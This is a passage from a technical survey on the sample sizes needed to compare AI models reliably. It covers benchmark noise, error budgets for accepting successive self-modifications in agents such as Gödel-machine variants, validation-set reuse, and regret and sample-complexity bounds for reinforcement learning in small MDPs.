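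Less closely related models disagree more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two models is about p(1 − p), where p is their success rate. For success rates near 61%, this means they disagree on about 24% of tasks, which raises the minimum number of tasks from 1,060 to about 2,500. A successor with a radically new design may therefore be harder to compare with its predecessor than a lightly modified one with the same lead.

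The table shows how long the minimum number of runs takes when a single machine does them one after another.

| Length of one task | Separate tasks (10,000 runs) | Same tasks, 10% disagreement (2,120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| A minute | 7 days | 35 hours |
| A day | 27 years | 5.8 years |
| A month | 830 years | 177 years |

Running many copies at once shortens the wait but leaves the total machine time unchanged. With a thousand copies, the month-long tasks would take ten months, or about three months with pairing. Somebody would also have to write and grade more than a thousand month-long tasks. Confirming a jump from 60% to 80% would take about 90 runs even without pairing, so a developer with enough machines could do it in a month.

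### Choosing among several candidates

Developers often have several variants to choose from. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, extend the bound to any number of candidates. They define a characteristic time T* for each problem and prove that the expected number of trials is at least T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ). The formula is

1/T* = max over w of min over λ of Σₐ wₐ·KL(μₐ, λₐ).

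Here μₐ is candidate a's true mean, wₐ is its share of the trials, and λ ranges over all worlds in which a different candidate is best. The tester chooses the shares that make the hardest of these worlds as easy as possible to rule out.

When results follow a bell curve, T* lies between the sum of 2σ²/Δₐ² over all candidates and twice that sum. Δₐ is the distance by which candidate a trails the winner or, for the winner, its lead over the runner-up. If one candidate succeeds on 62% of tasks and nine others on 60%, the minimum is about 40,000 runs, four times as many as with a single rival at 60%. The best plan gives a quarter of the runs to the winner and a twelfth to each of the others. If eight of the nine rivals succeed on only 52% of tasks, the minimum drops to between 10,000 and 11,700 runs, because most of the sum comes from candidates close to the winner.

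The best shares depend on the unknown means, so Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm estimates them as it goes. After each trial it calculates the shares that would be best if the current estimates were correct, then runs the candidate furthest below its share. It also gives every candidate at least about √t of the first t trials, because otherwise a few unlucky results could eliminate the best candidate for good. It stops when the current estimates fit the data sufficiently better than any means that would make a rival at least as good as the current leader. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that, on every problem, the expected number of trials approaches the lower bound as the permitted error rate shrinks to zero. The proof covers only this limit, but the algorithm also did well in simulations at 10% error.

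### When the number of trials is fixed

A developer may have a fixed number of tasks or a fixed amount of money to spend, and the goal is then to make a wrong choice as unlikely as possible within that budget. Kaufmann and colleagues show that for two systems with bell-curve results and known variances, this fixed-budget version is exactly as hard as the fixed-confidence one. For success-or-failure results, it is slightly easier in principle, but the best division of trials between the two systems depends on their unknown success rates. Running both equally often does almost as well. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) prove in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* that no algorithm can beat equal division on one success-or-failure problem without doing worse than it on another.

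Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the fixed-budget theory has a counterpart to T*, a formula for the difficulty of each problem that a single algorithm can attain on all of them. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proves that it has none with three or more candidates. The proof compares algorithms with an oracle that is given the true means and uses them to fix each candidate's share of the trials in advance. For both, the chance of error falls exponentially as the budget grows. But for every algorithm there is some problem on which the exponential rate is lower than the oracle's, by a factor of at least 1.17 with three candidates and 1.80 with ten. An algorithm choosing among ten candidates can therefore need 80% more trials than the oracle to reach the same very small error rate. The gap arises because the best division of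 the trials differs from problem to problem, and an algorithm that isn't given the true means can't match it on every problem.

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one while losing only logarithmic factors. The method splits the budget into stages and runs the original algorithm in each. The allowed error rate starts very low and rises with each stage until a run finishes within its share of the budget. The method then returns the arm chosen by that run.

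The known algorithms with the best worst-case error rates still take too much computation to be practical. For most families of algorithms, researchers also don't yet know which members have no rival in the family that does better on every problem.

### What real test sets can detect

Most language-model evaluations have a fixed and often small number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, has 500, and Wang notes that Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has fewer than 100. By Wang's rule of thumb, if two models each attempt 500 tasks once and succeed on about 60% of them, their success rates must differ by about 4.3 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 100 tasks, they must differ by almost ten points.

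Part of the noise comes from the choice of tasks and part from the models themselves, which can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the second part with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported gain of two or three points can be pure luck. Noise persisted even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word.

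Simpler tasks can be much less noisy. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models call software functions correctly. At temperature 0, only 0.7% to 2.7% of items ever changed result between runs. A long software task gives small early differences more opportunity to grow.

Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces the noise from the models but not the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang calculates that without pairing or averaging, two models with success rates near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Either method alone reduces the required difference to eight points, and using both reduces it to between two and four.

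Averaging still takes many runs. In one training experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that the models' own randomness contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of tasks. Running each task 36 times instead of once would make effects a quarter of the size detectable. Using about 18 times as many fresh tasks would do the same with half as many runs, but someone would have to create them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Bjarnason and co-authors, who found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs through the 500 tasks and a one-point gain about 36, the fourfold increase that the 1/Δ² rule predicts. If both systems need nine runs, detecting the two-point gain takes 9,000 attempts.

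Some evaluators defend small test sets by arguing that very hard tasks are more informative. If a system solved a famous open problem, nobody would object to a sample size of one. Wang replies that such a success is very unlikely beforehand, so the test usually ends in a failure that reveals almost nothing. Once systems start solving some of the tasks, ordinary statistics apply again. Wang also points out that evaluators discard most of the information from a long task when they record only whether the system succeeded.

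### Cheaper comparisons

A tester can use more of that information by grading the results. Among scores between 0 and 1 with a given average, pass-or-fail scores vary the most. If partial credit reduced the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.20 while the successor kept its two-point lead, the minimum without pairing would fall from 10,000 runs to about 1,700. This assumes that an extra point of partial credit is worth the same to the developer wherever it comes from. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (Luong, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning only one yes-or-no fact about each graded result raises the worst-case number of runs by a factor of order ln(σ/Δ), even if the tester chooses the question each time. This factor grows as the gap between the systems shrinks.

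A developer can also decide that small differences don't matter, for example by accepting either system when the two are within one point of each other. The tester then only has to rule out worlds in which the incumbent leads by more than a point. These worlds differ more from the true one, so the minimum in the original example falls from 10,000 runs to about 4,500. However, each replacement could lose up to a point, and these losses could add up over many replacements.

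Sometimes a developer wants to show that two systems are practically equal, for instance when the new one is a cheaper version of the old one. Singh's method is to state a margin in advance and test whether the difference lies within it. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough test would find none between almost any two systems. If the systems disagree on 12% of items and the margin is two points, the test needs 1,855 items to have an 80% chance of confirming equality when the true difference is zero. A one-point margin requires four times as many, and the number grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that compressed models matched the originals and found none that stated a margin in advance.

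When the real task takes a month, a quicker substitute may save the most time. *DeltaSelect* (2026) compares coding systems on a fixed subset of a longer benchmark. Its score is meant only for comparing a baseline with a candidate on those tasks, and its error estimate covers only the randomness between runs. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small subsets agreed less with the full benchmark for models whose accuracy was close to that of many others. Substitutes are therefore least reliable when the two systems perform similarly, which is also when the full test needs the most trials. If a substitute ranks the systems in the wrong order, running more trials on it only makes the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

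Every calculation here also assumes that the scoring stays fixed. In a small experiment, Singh kept a model's output on a mathematics test the same and changed only the rule for extracting final answers. The model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

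## Accepting self-modifications one after another

A system that keeps modifying itself needs a long series of reliable comparisons, not just the one needed for a single replacement, because it builds each new version on the changes it has already accepted. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for most changes to a modern AI system, so practical versions of the idea test each change on a sample of tasks. Any test can be wrong, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of tests.

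### An error budget

Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a change that doesn't help. After 14 such changes, the chance that at least one has passed is 51%, and after 100 it is 99.4%. If the error rate stays fixed and useless proposals keep coming, the learner will eventually accept one.

The remedy is to make later tests stricter, so that the error rates of all the tests add up to no more than a chosen total δ. One way is to give test number k an error rate of

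αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)).

This equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so adding up the rates cancels everything except the first δ. With δ = 5%, the first test has an error rate of 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-improvement procedure based on this budget. The system can use any data to invent and screen changes. Before adopting a change, it must freeze the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule, set aside the error allowance αₖ, and then draw fresh test cases and run both versions on them. If the evidence is strong enough, the candidate becomes the current version. A failed test also uses up its allowance. The system can't edit the evaluator or the record of allowances used.

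The probability of ever accepting a non-improving change is then at most δ. Given everything that happened before test k, the candidate's true gain is a fixed but unknown number. If it is zero or negative, the candidate passes the test on fresh evidence with probability at most αₖ. The probability of at least one such mistake is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most δ. This argument holds however earlier results influence later proposals. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's true score never falls. The theorem does not guarantee that the score rises, since a system that rejects every change also satisfies it.

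The tester can measure the evidence by betting. The tester starts with one unit of money and, whenever exactly one version solves a task, stakes a fixed fraction of the money on the candidate. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore check the total after every task and accept the candidate as soon as it reaches 1/α. If the tester stakes half the money each time, eight straight wins are enough at an error rate of 5%, but the tenth test in the budget above would require 19.

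Stricter tests need more data, but the increase is only logarithmic. Wu and colleagues show that a true gain of μ passes a simpler, fixed-length test with probability at least 1 − β if the number of fresh cases exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

For a two-point gain and β = 20%, this is about 51,000 cases at the first test and 113,000 at the hundredth. The authors stress that the formula is sufficient for this test, not a lower bound for every test. The formula allows for far noisier comparisons than usual. If the two versions disagree on only 10% of tasks, an ordinary paired test needs about 2,000 cases at the first level.

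### What the budget bought in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried the procedure on a program that computes integrals by dividing a range into intervals. Its score was the share of 36 integrals it computed to within a set tolerance. The program started with 16 intervals, and each proposal moved that number up or down a list of seven settings between 8 and 64. They did 2,000 runs at each of two tolerances, with 40 rounds per run. A candidate passed screening if it did better on eight sampled tasks. Under the stricter rules, it then faced a confirmation test of up to 1,024 more tasks. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.001.

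| Acceptance rule | Runs with a non-improving change | Final success rate | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation with error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Every run that went wrong under screening alone accepted at least one change that made the solver worse. These runs still ended less than two points behind on average, presumably because later rounds made up much of the loss. At a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no mistakes. All three rules that accepted changes raised the success rate from 33.3% to 61.0%, and the error budget used about three times as many evaluations as screening alone.

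In a second set of simulations, the error budget reduced the share of runs in which the system accepted a non-improving change from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and it lowered the system's final score in all four settings. In the two settings where improvements were smallest, the system accepted about 0.3 helpful changes per run instead of 1.3. A better test could not have avoided all of this loss, because each test used at most 512 observations, and by the tenth test the error allowance was so small that any test would have missed a gain of 0.10 at least 85% of the time.

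The procedure also worked on a real, though short, training run. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, then trained three copies further at different learning rates. They compared the most promising copy with the original on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. Only the copy was right on 3,941 draws and only the original was right on 954, so the system adopted the copy. In the second round, the best candidate gained 0.43 points on the development images, but it won 401 of the confirmation draws and lost 405, so the system kept the existing version. On a separate set of 12,804 images, the rejected candidate was ahead by five images. If that lead is real, confirming it at the second round's error rate would take more than two million images.

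Each confirmation test took about half a minute here, compared with four hours of training. But under conditions that Wu and colleagues spell out, a system that never increases the amount of evidence per test must eventually stop accepting changes. With at most N yes-or-no observations, any set of results is at most 2ᴺ times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. A real improvement therefore passes test k with probability at most 2ᴺ × αₖ, and these probabilities have a finite sum. For 512 observations, the resulting limit is too large to matter in practice. A system whose gains stay the same size can avoid this limit by increasing the number of observations with the logarithm of k.

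### Losses on tasks that the system already solved

Systems that modify themselves usually work from their failures, and a repair for one task can break another. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that edit their harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. Let Z be the share of tasks on which the current agent fails, and let L be what better results on those tasks add to the overall score. Let D be the largest average change, up or down, that the acceptance rule permits on tasks the agent already solved. In the worst case all of that change is loss, so

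overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

If an agent solves 90% of tasks and D is five points, L must exceed 4.5 points to guarantee an improvement. The candidate has to repair almost half of the remaining failures.

This requirement gets harder to meet as failures become rarer. Cai and colleagues show that their first rule can't accept any modification once the agent's score reaches 1 − (1 − Z) × D − e, where e is the total evaluation error. If D is five points, e is two, and the score is the share of tasks solved, this limit is 93.3%. At that score, a candidate that repaired every remaining failure would add only 6.7 points, but the rule requires a gain of more than 6.7 points, which is the sum of 4.7 for possible losses and two for error.

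A second rule passes this ceiling by subtracting the losses measured for each candidate instead of the largest permitted change. A candidate that repairs half of the remaining failures and breaks nothing can then pass, provided that the evaluation error is below 3.3 points. The first ceiling therefore comes from the acceptance rule and doesn't measure how good the agent could become. Evaluation error still matters, because a gain can't be larger than the distance u to a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any reliable rule needs a number of runs of order at least 1/u. Their rule uses order 1/u² tasks with order 1/u² runs on each, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of runs needed could lie anywhere between order 1/u and order 1/u⁴.

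In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks, the validation rule accepted only two of 288 proposed modifications in a test with 48 tasks. The agent was producing improvements but didn't have enough evidence to adopt them. Repeated runs on other tasks suggested that between 26% and 39% of the modifications met the target, depending on how the agent generated them. For one rejected modification, fresh runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks.

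### The cost of shrinking gains

If each improvement is half as large as the last and the noise stays the same, the 1/Δ² rule means that each confirmation needs four times as many samples as the last. But smaller changes often affect fewer tasks, so the versions disagree less often and a paired comparison is less noisy. In the ImageNet run, the versions disagreed on 19.6% of draws in the first round and on 3.2% in the second. If disagreement halves along with the gain, the number of samples only doubles. The table applies the lower bound for paired tests at 5% error to both cases.

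| Gain in points | Minimum tasks, 10% disagreement throughout | Minimum tasks, disagreement halves too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| 1 | 4,240 | 2,120 |
| 0.5 | 17,000 | 4,240 |
| 0.25 | 68,000 | 8,480 |
| 0.125 | 271,000 | 17,000 |

However long this series continues, the gains add up to less than four points, and the first five total 3.9. A system that stops there because further tests need too many samples gives up very little, unless tiny gains are valuable in themselves. If each gain stays at two points, later tests need more samples only because the error allowance shrinks. Statistical requirements alone therefore can't stop steady progress. The number of samples needed rises steeply when progress is already slowing for other reasons.

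### Rationing evaluations

Existing self-modifying systems do far less evaluation than these guarantees require. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code while the language model inside it stays fixed. The system tests each new version on ten tasks, then tests those that can still edit code on 50 more. Only versions that solve over 40% of these 60 tasks and rank among the top two so far go on to a test on 200 tasks. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, cost about $22,000.

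At a success rate near 50%, a score from 60 tasks has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the machine can't reliably detect small improvements. It keeps nearly every working version in an archive and chooses which to modify next at random, favouring high scorers with few descendants, so a mistaken judgement rarely ends a line of development. Twice in the lineage of the final agent, a version scored below its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier version. Progress was slower when the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest version.

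In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) allocate evaluations one task at a time. Their system counts each version's successes and failures. To choose which version to test next, it draws a plausible success rate for each one based on its record and picks the version with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, soon stops testing versions that keep failing but still gives uncertain ones a chance. To choose which version to modify, the system pools each version's record with those of its descendants, because an agent that scores well may be bad at producing better agents. On a 60-task set, the pooled record correlated at 0.78 with the best score among a version's descendants, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin machine's measure.

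The system creates a new version only when the number of evaluations so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. After 800 evaluations, that allows about 55 versions with an average of 15 evaluations each. At 60 evaluations each, the same 800 evaluations would cover 13 versions. With 800 evaluations and the same starting agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks in 517 processor-hours, and the Darwin machine reached 53.3% in 1,231. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore solved only two more tasks, but it used less than half the processor time. In a longer run of 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks, its success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the system had never seen, the rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

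A newly created version has no record, so *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) scores a code edit before running it, using information about the parent and the edit.

### Reusing one validation set

Fresh test cases are often scarce, so most self-modifying systems test every change on the same ones. A system can then fit the test set by trial and error. If each proposal reverses its answer to a different one of 100 yes-or-no test questions, and it keeps every change that raises its score, it will reach 100% after at most 100 proposals without getting any better at new questions. Keeping the answers secret doesn't prevent this, because each decision to accept or reject a change reveals something about them.

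The Darwin machine probably had a milder form of this problem. On a 50-task subset of Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, its success rate rose from 14% to 38%. The final agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, although the starting agent scored almost the same on both.

The effect is stronger when the validation set is tiny. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) let small language models revise their own prompts and keep any revision that raised their score on 40 reused problems. When no large improvement was available, the models accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on separate problems. The weakest model lost 4.9 points. A betting test like the one described above accepted almost nothing in the same conditions, and in another experiment it found the one real improvement among useless proposals. The test's 5% guarantee applies to each candidate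 separately, and the theory doesn't cover the effect of reusing the problems to generate the next candidate.

A system with plenty of data can draw fresh tasks for every round of testing. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that with K candidates in each of T rounds and m fresh tasks per round, no measured gain overstates the true gain by more than √(2 ln(KT/δ)/m), with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten candidates in each of 100 rounds and δ = 0.05, a margin of two points requires about 50,000 tasks per round, or five million in all. Testing a single candidate once would take about 15,000. Adding candidates to a round requires few extra tasks, and most of the total comes from replacing the test set 100 times.

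Careful reuse falls between these extremes. If all k questions are fixed in advance, answering them to within a tolerance of ε takes order log k/ε² samples, as *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) recounts. If each question can depend on earlier answers, adding random noise to every answer keeps the number to order √k/ε², because the noise hides the peculiarities of individual samples. Ignoring constants, 100 questions at a tolerance of 0.02 take about 11,500 samples if fixed in advance, 25,000 with noisy reuse and 250,000 with fresh data each time. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) cautions that the proven constants are large, so reuse has a guaranteed advantage only when the dataset and the number of rounds are both large.

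*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) proves that one dataset can in principle answer a nearly exponential number of such questions. But *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) shows that no efficient algorithm can answer as many as n³ questions from n samples. When features far outnumber samples, a similar limit holds even with unlimited computing power.

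### Bundling, undoing and accepting more risk

A system can test several changes together as a bundle. Ten changes worth 0.2 points each add up to two points if their effects are independent. If each change affects 1% of tasks, confirming them one by one takes at least 106,000 tasks in total, while confirming the bundle takes about 1,060. The bundle may include harmful changes, though, and it passes only if the good ones outweigh them. Bundling therefore works best for a system whose proposals are good on average.

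A learner could also adopt changes freely and undo those that turn out badly. Wang and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's older Success-Story Algorithm, which periodically reverses modifications that were not followed by higher long-term rewards. Detecting a two-point loss takes as much evidence as confirming a two-point gain, but ordinary use may supply that evidence without extra testing. However, some effects are irreversible. Wei and colleagues give the examples of a robot that injures someone and a patient who misses the period when treatment would have worked.

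The most far-reaching reply is that a system can improve without being certain that each change helps. Suppose half of all proposals add two points and half subtract two, and that versions disagree on 10% of tasks. A system that tests each proposal on 100 fresh tasks and keeps it if the score rises will accept about 68% of the good changes and 21% of the bad ones. It gains about 0.47 points per proposal, or 4.7 points per thousand tasks. With a test that has a 5% error rate, the system gains 0.9 points per proposal but needs at least 1,060 tasks for each, so it improves less than a fifth as fast per task.

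The comparison reverses if only one proposal in ten is good. The lenient system then loses a quarter of a point per proposal, while the strict one still gains a tenth of a point. How much testing a self-modifying system needs therefore depends heavily on how often its proposals are good. It also depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A coding agent can tolerate many small losses on the way to a better version, but a change that disables a safety check may do its damage before the next test.

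## Exploring an unknown world with few states

An agent that acts in the world often changes what comes next, whereas a developer's test of a system on one task has no effect on the next task. A robot that turns left at a junction sees the left-hand corridor and has to find its way back before it can learn anything about the right-hand one. Its actions therefore determine both the reward it collects and the data it receives.

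Researchers usually model this situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). The world has S states, and in each of them the agent chooses one of A actions. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, the action and the step number. An episode lasts H steps, called the horizon, and then the agent returns to the start. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, and it has to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, whose expected total reward is close to the best possible. The bounds below cover worlds in which experience of one state may give no information about another. The agent then needs data on every state, which is practical only if there are few of them.

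### A world with one state

With a single state and one-step episodes, an MDP is a bandit with K arms, whose worst-case regret over T trials is of order √(KT). The hard case is again K coins, all fair except one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + Δ. Detecting the bias takes about 1/Δ² flips per coin, but a learner that divides its trials equally can flip each coin only T/K times, which is too few when Δ is smaller than √(K/T). It then spends much of the run on the wrong arms, and its regret is about ΔT, which is about √(KT) when Δ is just below that threshold.

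Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give a proof for larger worlds that also works for a bandit. Let Nₐ be the number of trials of arm a. Write E₀ for an average in a reference world where every coin is fair, and Eₐ for an average in the world where arm a has the edge. The regret in that world is Δ × (T − Eₐ[Nₐ]). Its record differs from the reference world's only through flips of arm a, and for Δ up to 1/4 each such flip adds a divergence of at most 4Δ². Pinsker's inequality then limits how much more often the learner can choose arm a because of its edge:

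Eₐ[Nₐ]/T ≤ E₀[Nₐ]/T + Δ√(2E₀[Nₐ]).

In the reference world the trials of all the arms add up to T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their square roots add up to at most √(KT). Averaging over the K worlds gives

average regret ≥ TΔ × (1 − 1/K − Δ√(2T/K)).

Choosing Δ = (1 − 1/K) × √(K/(8T)) makes the right-hand side largest. The average regret is then at least (1 − 1/K)² × √(KT)/(4√2), and the regret in at least one of the worlds must be at least the average. For ten arms and 100,000 trials, the edge Δ is 0.3 percentage points and the regret is at least 143, compared with 50 from the general constant of 1/20.

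On a fixed problem, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any generally good strategy eventually loses at least about ln T times the sum of Δₐ/KLₐ over the inferior arms, where Δₐ is arm a's shortfall and KLₐ is its divergence from the best arm. If nine arms give a reward 50% of the time and one does so 55% of the time, this bound is about 1,860 units of reward after a billion trials, while the worst-case bound is about 14,300.

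The two bounds are compatible because the hardest edge shrinks as T grows, to about 0.003 percentage points at a billion trials. If the edge stays at five percentage points, the learner eventually has more than enough data to detect it, and each tenfold increase in T adds only about 206 units of regret.

One simple rule comes close to both bounds. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln(T²/δ)/N) to the average reward of an arm tried N times, where δ is a small error allowance, and then picks the arm with the highest total. The learner therefore returns to arms that have given high rewards or that it has tried only a few times. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the rule's expected regret is at most 8√(KT ln(T²/δ)) on every problem, and also at most 10 ln(T²/δ) times the sum of 1/Δₐ over the inferior arms.

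### A bandit hidden in a tree

To extend the bound to many states, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues build a world that contains a bandit problem with very many arms. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it can stay for up to a third of the episode. When it leaves, it walks down a tree in which each action leads to a different branch. At the leaves, every action sends it to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except that one action, at one leaf and one particular step, makes the good state slightly more likely. The agent stays in whichever state it reaches until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step for at least the last third of the episode, and the bad state gives no reward.

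Each combination of step, leaf and action works like an arm. There are H/3 possible steps, at least S/4 leaves and A actions, which makes at least HSA/12 arms, and an episode tests only one of them. Since the good state pays at least H/3, an edge of about 6ε/H is enough to make a policy that misses the special arm worse than the best by more than ε. Detecting such an edge takes order H²/ε² episodes per arm. Multiplying by the number of arms gives a total of order

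H³SA/ε² episodes.

The exact theorem is that, on some MDP, any learner that finds a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ needs at least H³SA × ln(1/δ)/(3,456ε²) episodes on average. It holds when ε is at most H/24, δ is at most 1/16, and the horizon is at least about three times the depth of the tree.

The regret bound follows from the same world. A bandit with order HSA arms has a regret of order √(HSA × episodes) when each success gives a reward of 1. Here a success gives a reward of order H, so the regret is of order √(H³SA × episodes) when there are at least HSA episodes. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner no longer has to find the right moment to act, and H³ becomes H² in both bounds.

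In a world with 1,000 states, ten actions and a horizon of 100, the total reward lies between 0 and 100, so an error of 1% of this range means ε = 1. Ignoring constants, the learner needs 10¹⁰ episodes, which is about 32,000 years of experience for a single agent taking one step per second. With the theorem's constant of 1/3,456 and a 5% chance of failure, the proven minimum is much lower, at roughly nine million episodes, or 27 years. The true worst case lies between this minimum and what the best algorithms can guarantee.

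### How close algorithms come

Most algorithms for this problem extend the bonus rule for bandits. UCBVI, the best-known one, counts how often each action has led from each state to each other state, and uses these counts to estimate the transition probabilities. It adds a bonus to the value of each action, and this bonus shrinks with the number of visits. It then computes the best policy for this optimistic version of the world by working backwards from the last step, plays that policy for one episode and updates the counts.

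These algorithms match the lower bound only up to powers of log K, where K is the number of episodes. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) lists nine of them and finds that the extra factor in the regret ranges from about √(log K) to (log K)³. At 10¹⁰ episodes, that is about 5 to 12,000. The factor comes from the size of the bonus, which has to include a logarithm of K to keep every estimate optimistic throughout the run with high probability. The larger bonus makes the learner over-explore, which adds regret in every episode.

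Zamir and colleagues remove the factor by letting the logarithm shrink as visits accumulate. Some estimates then fall below the true value, so the usual proof no longer works. They show instead that an underestimate at one step grows by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/(4H) as it passes back to the step before, so over a whole episode it no more than doubles. Their algorithm's expected regret is of order

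√(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)².

The first term matches the lower bound up to a constant, which no earlier algorithm had achieved. Zamir and colleagues credit ChatGPT with helping to remove two of the logarithms, one in H and one in S.

The second term dominates until K is well above H³S³A. In the example this is 10¹⁶ episodes, a million times the 10¹⁰ that the task should take. UCBVI has a similar threshold. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) reports that an algorithm called MVP avoids this threshold and matches the bound for any number of episodes, apart from extra logarithmic factors. Among other changes, MVP recomputes the estimated world only when the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step reaches a power of two, so the proof has to cover far fewer versions of the estimated world.

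A regret guarantee also gives a bound on sample complexity. If the learner plays until its average regret per episode is of order ε, a policy picked at random from those it has played is probably within order ε of the best. Repeating the run order log(1/δ) times and testing the resulting policies reduces the probability of failure to δ. Since the average regret after K episodes is of order √(H³SA/K), this takes order H³SA/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

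### What a simulator saves

So far the learner has used online exploration, playing every episode from the start. It may have to pass through many familiar states to reach one it needs to study. With a generative model, it could request a sample transition from any state, action and step directly. The model must sample from the true transition probabilities, so a simulator with errors doesn't qualify. A laboratory that can set up its apparatus in any condition on demand has a generative model.

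*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses the most obvious way to use a generative model. The learner draws the same number of samples for every combination of state, action and step, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and computes the best policy as if the estimates were correct. Up to logarithmic factors, order H³/ε² samples per combination are enough for any ε up to H. There are SAH combinations, so the total is of order SAH⁴/ε².

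This figure is larger than the SAH³/ε² for online exploration only because it counts transitions rather than episodes. Each episode contains H transitions, so both totals are of order SAH⁴/ε² transitions, or 10¹² in the example. Chi and colleagues make the same comparison and add that no algorithm can improve on this order, even with a generative model.

The tree world doesn't explain why. There a generative model would save a lot, because the learner could sample the leaves directly and test an arm with one transition instead of a 100-step episode. The worst case for a generative model is a different world, in which the agent tends to stay where it is. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, introduced this construction for problems without episodes. In these problems each later reward counts for less by a factor of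 γ per step, and 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. When ε and δ are small, estimating the values of all the actions takes at least order

SA × log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions.

Chen and colleagues extend this to finding a good policy and work through a simple version of the world. One state gives a reward of 1 per step. At each step the agent either stays there, with high probability, or moves permanently to a state with no reward. With γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, the state is worth 75 units if the chance of staying is 99.66% and about 77 if it is 99.70%. The tiny difference in probability matters because it applies at every step. By the two-point method, telling the two probabilities apart with 95% reliability takes about 125,000 transitions, even if the learner can request them at will. In the worst case, the learner faces this problem for every action in every state.

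The exponent of the horizon is three in this version and four in the episodic one because the probabilities here don't change from step to step. When they do, the learner has H times as many probabilities to estimate.

So in small worlds, a generative model doesn't lower the order of the worst-case number of samples, though it can help in particular worlds and matters much more in large ones. A generative model also allows a stronger guarantee. Li and colleagues' policy is within ε of the best from every state at every step, whereas the guarantee for online exploration covers only the total reward from the usual start. An online learner may know nothing about states it rarely reaches, which is a problem if it later ends up in one.

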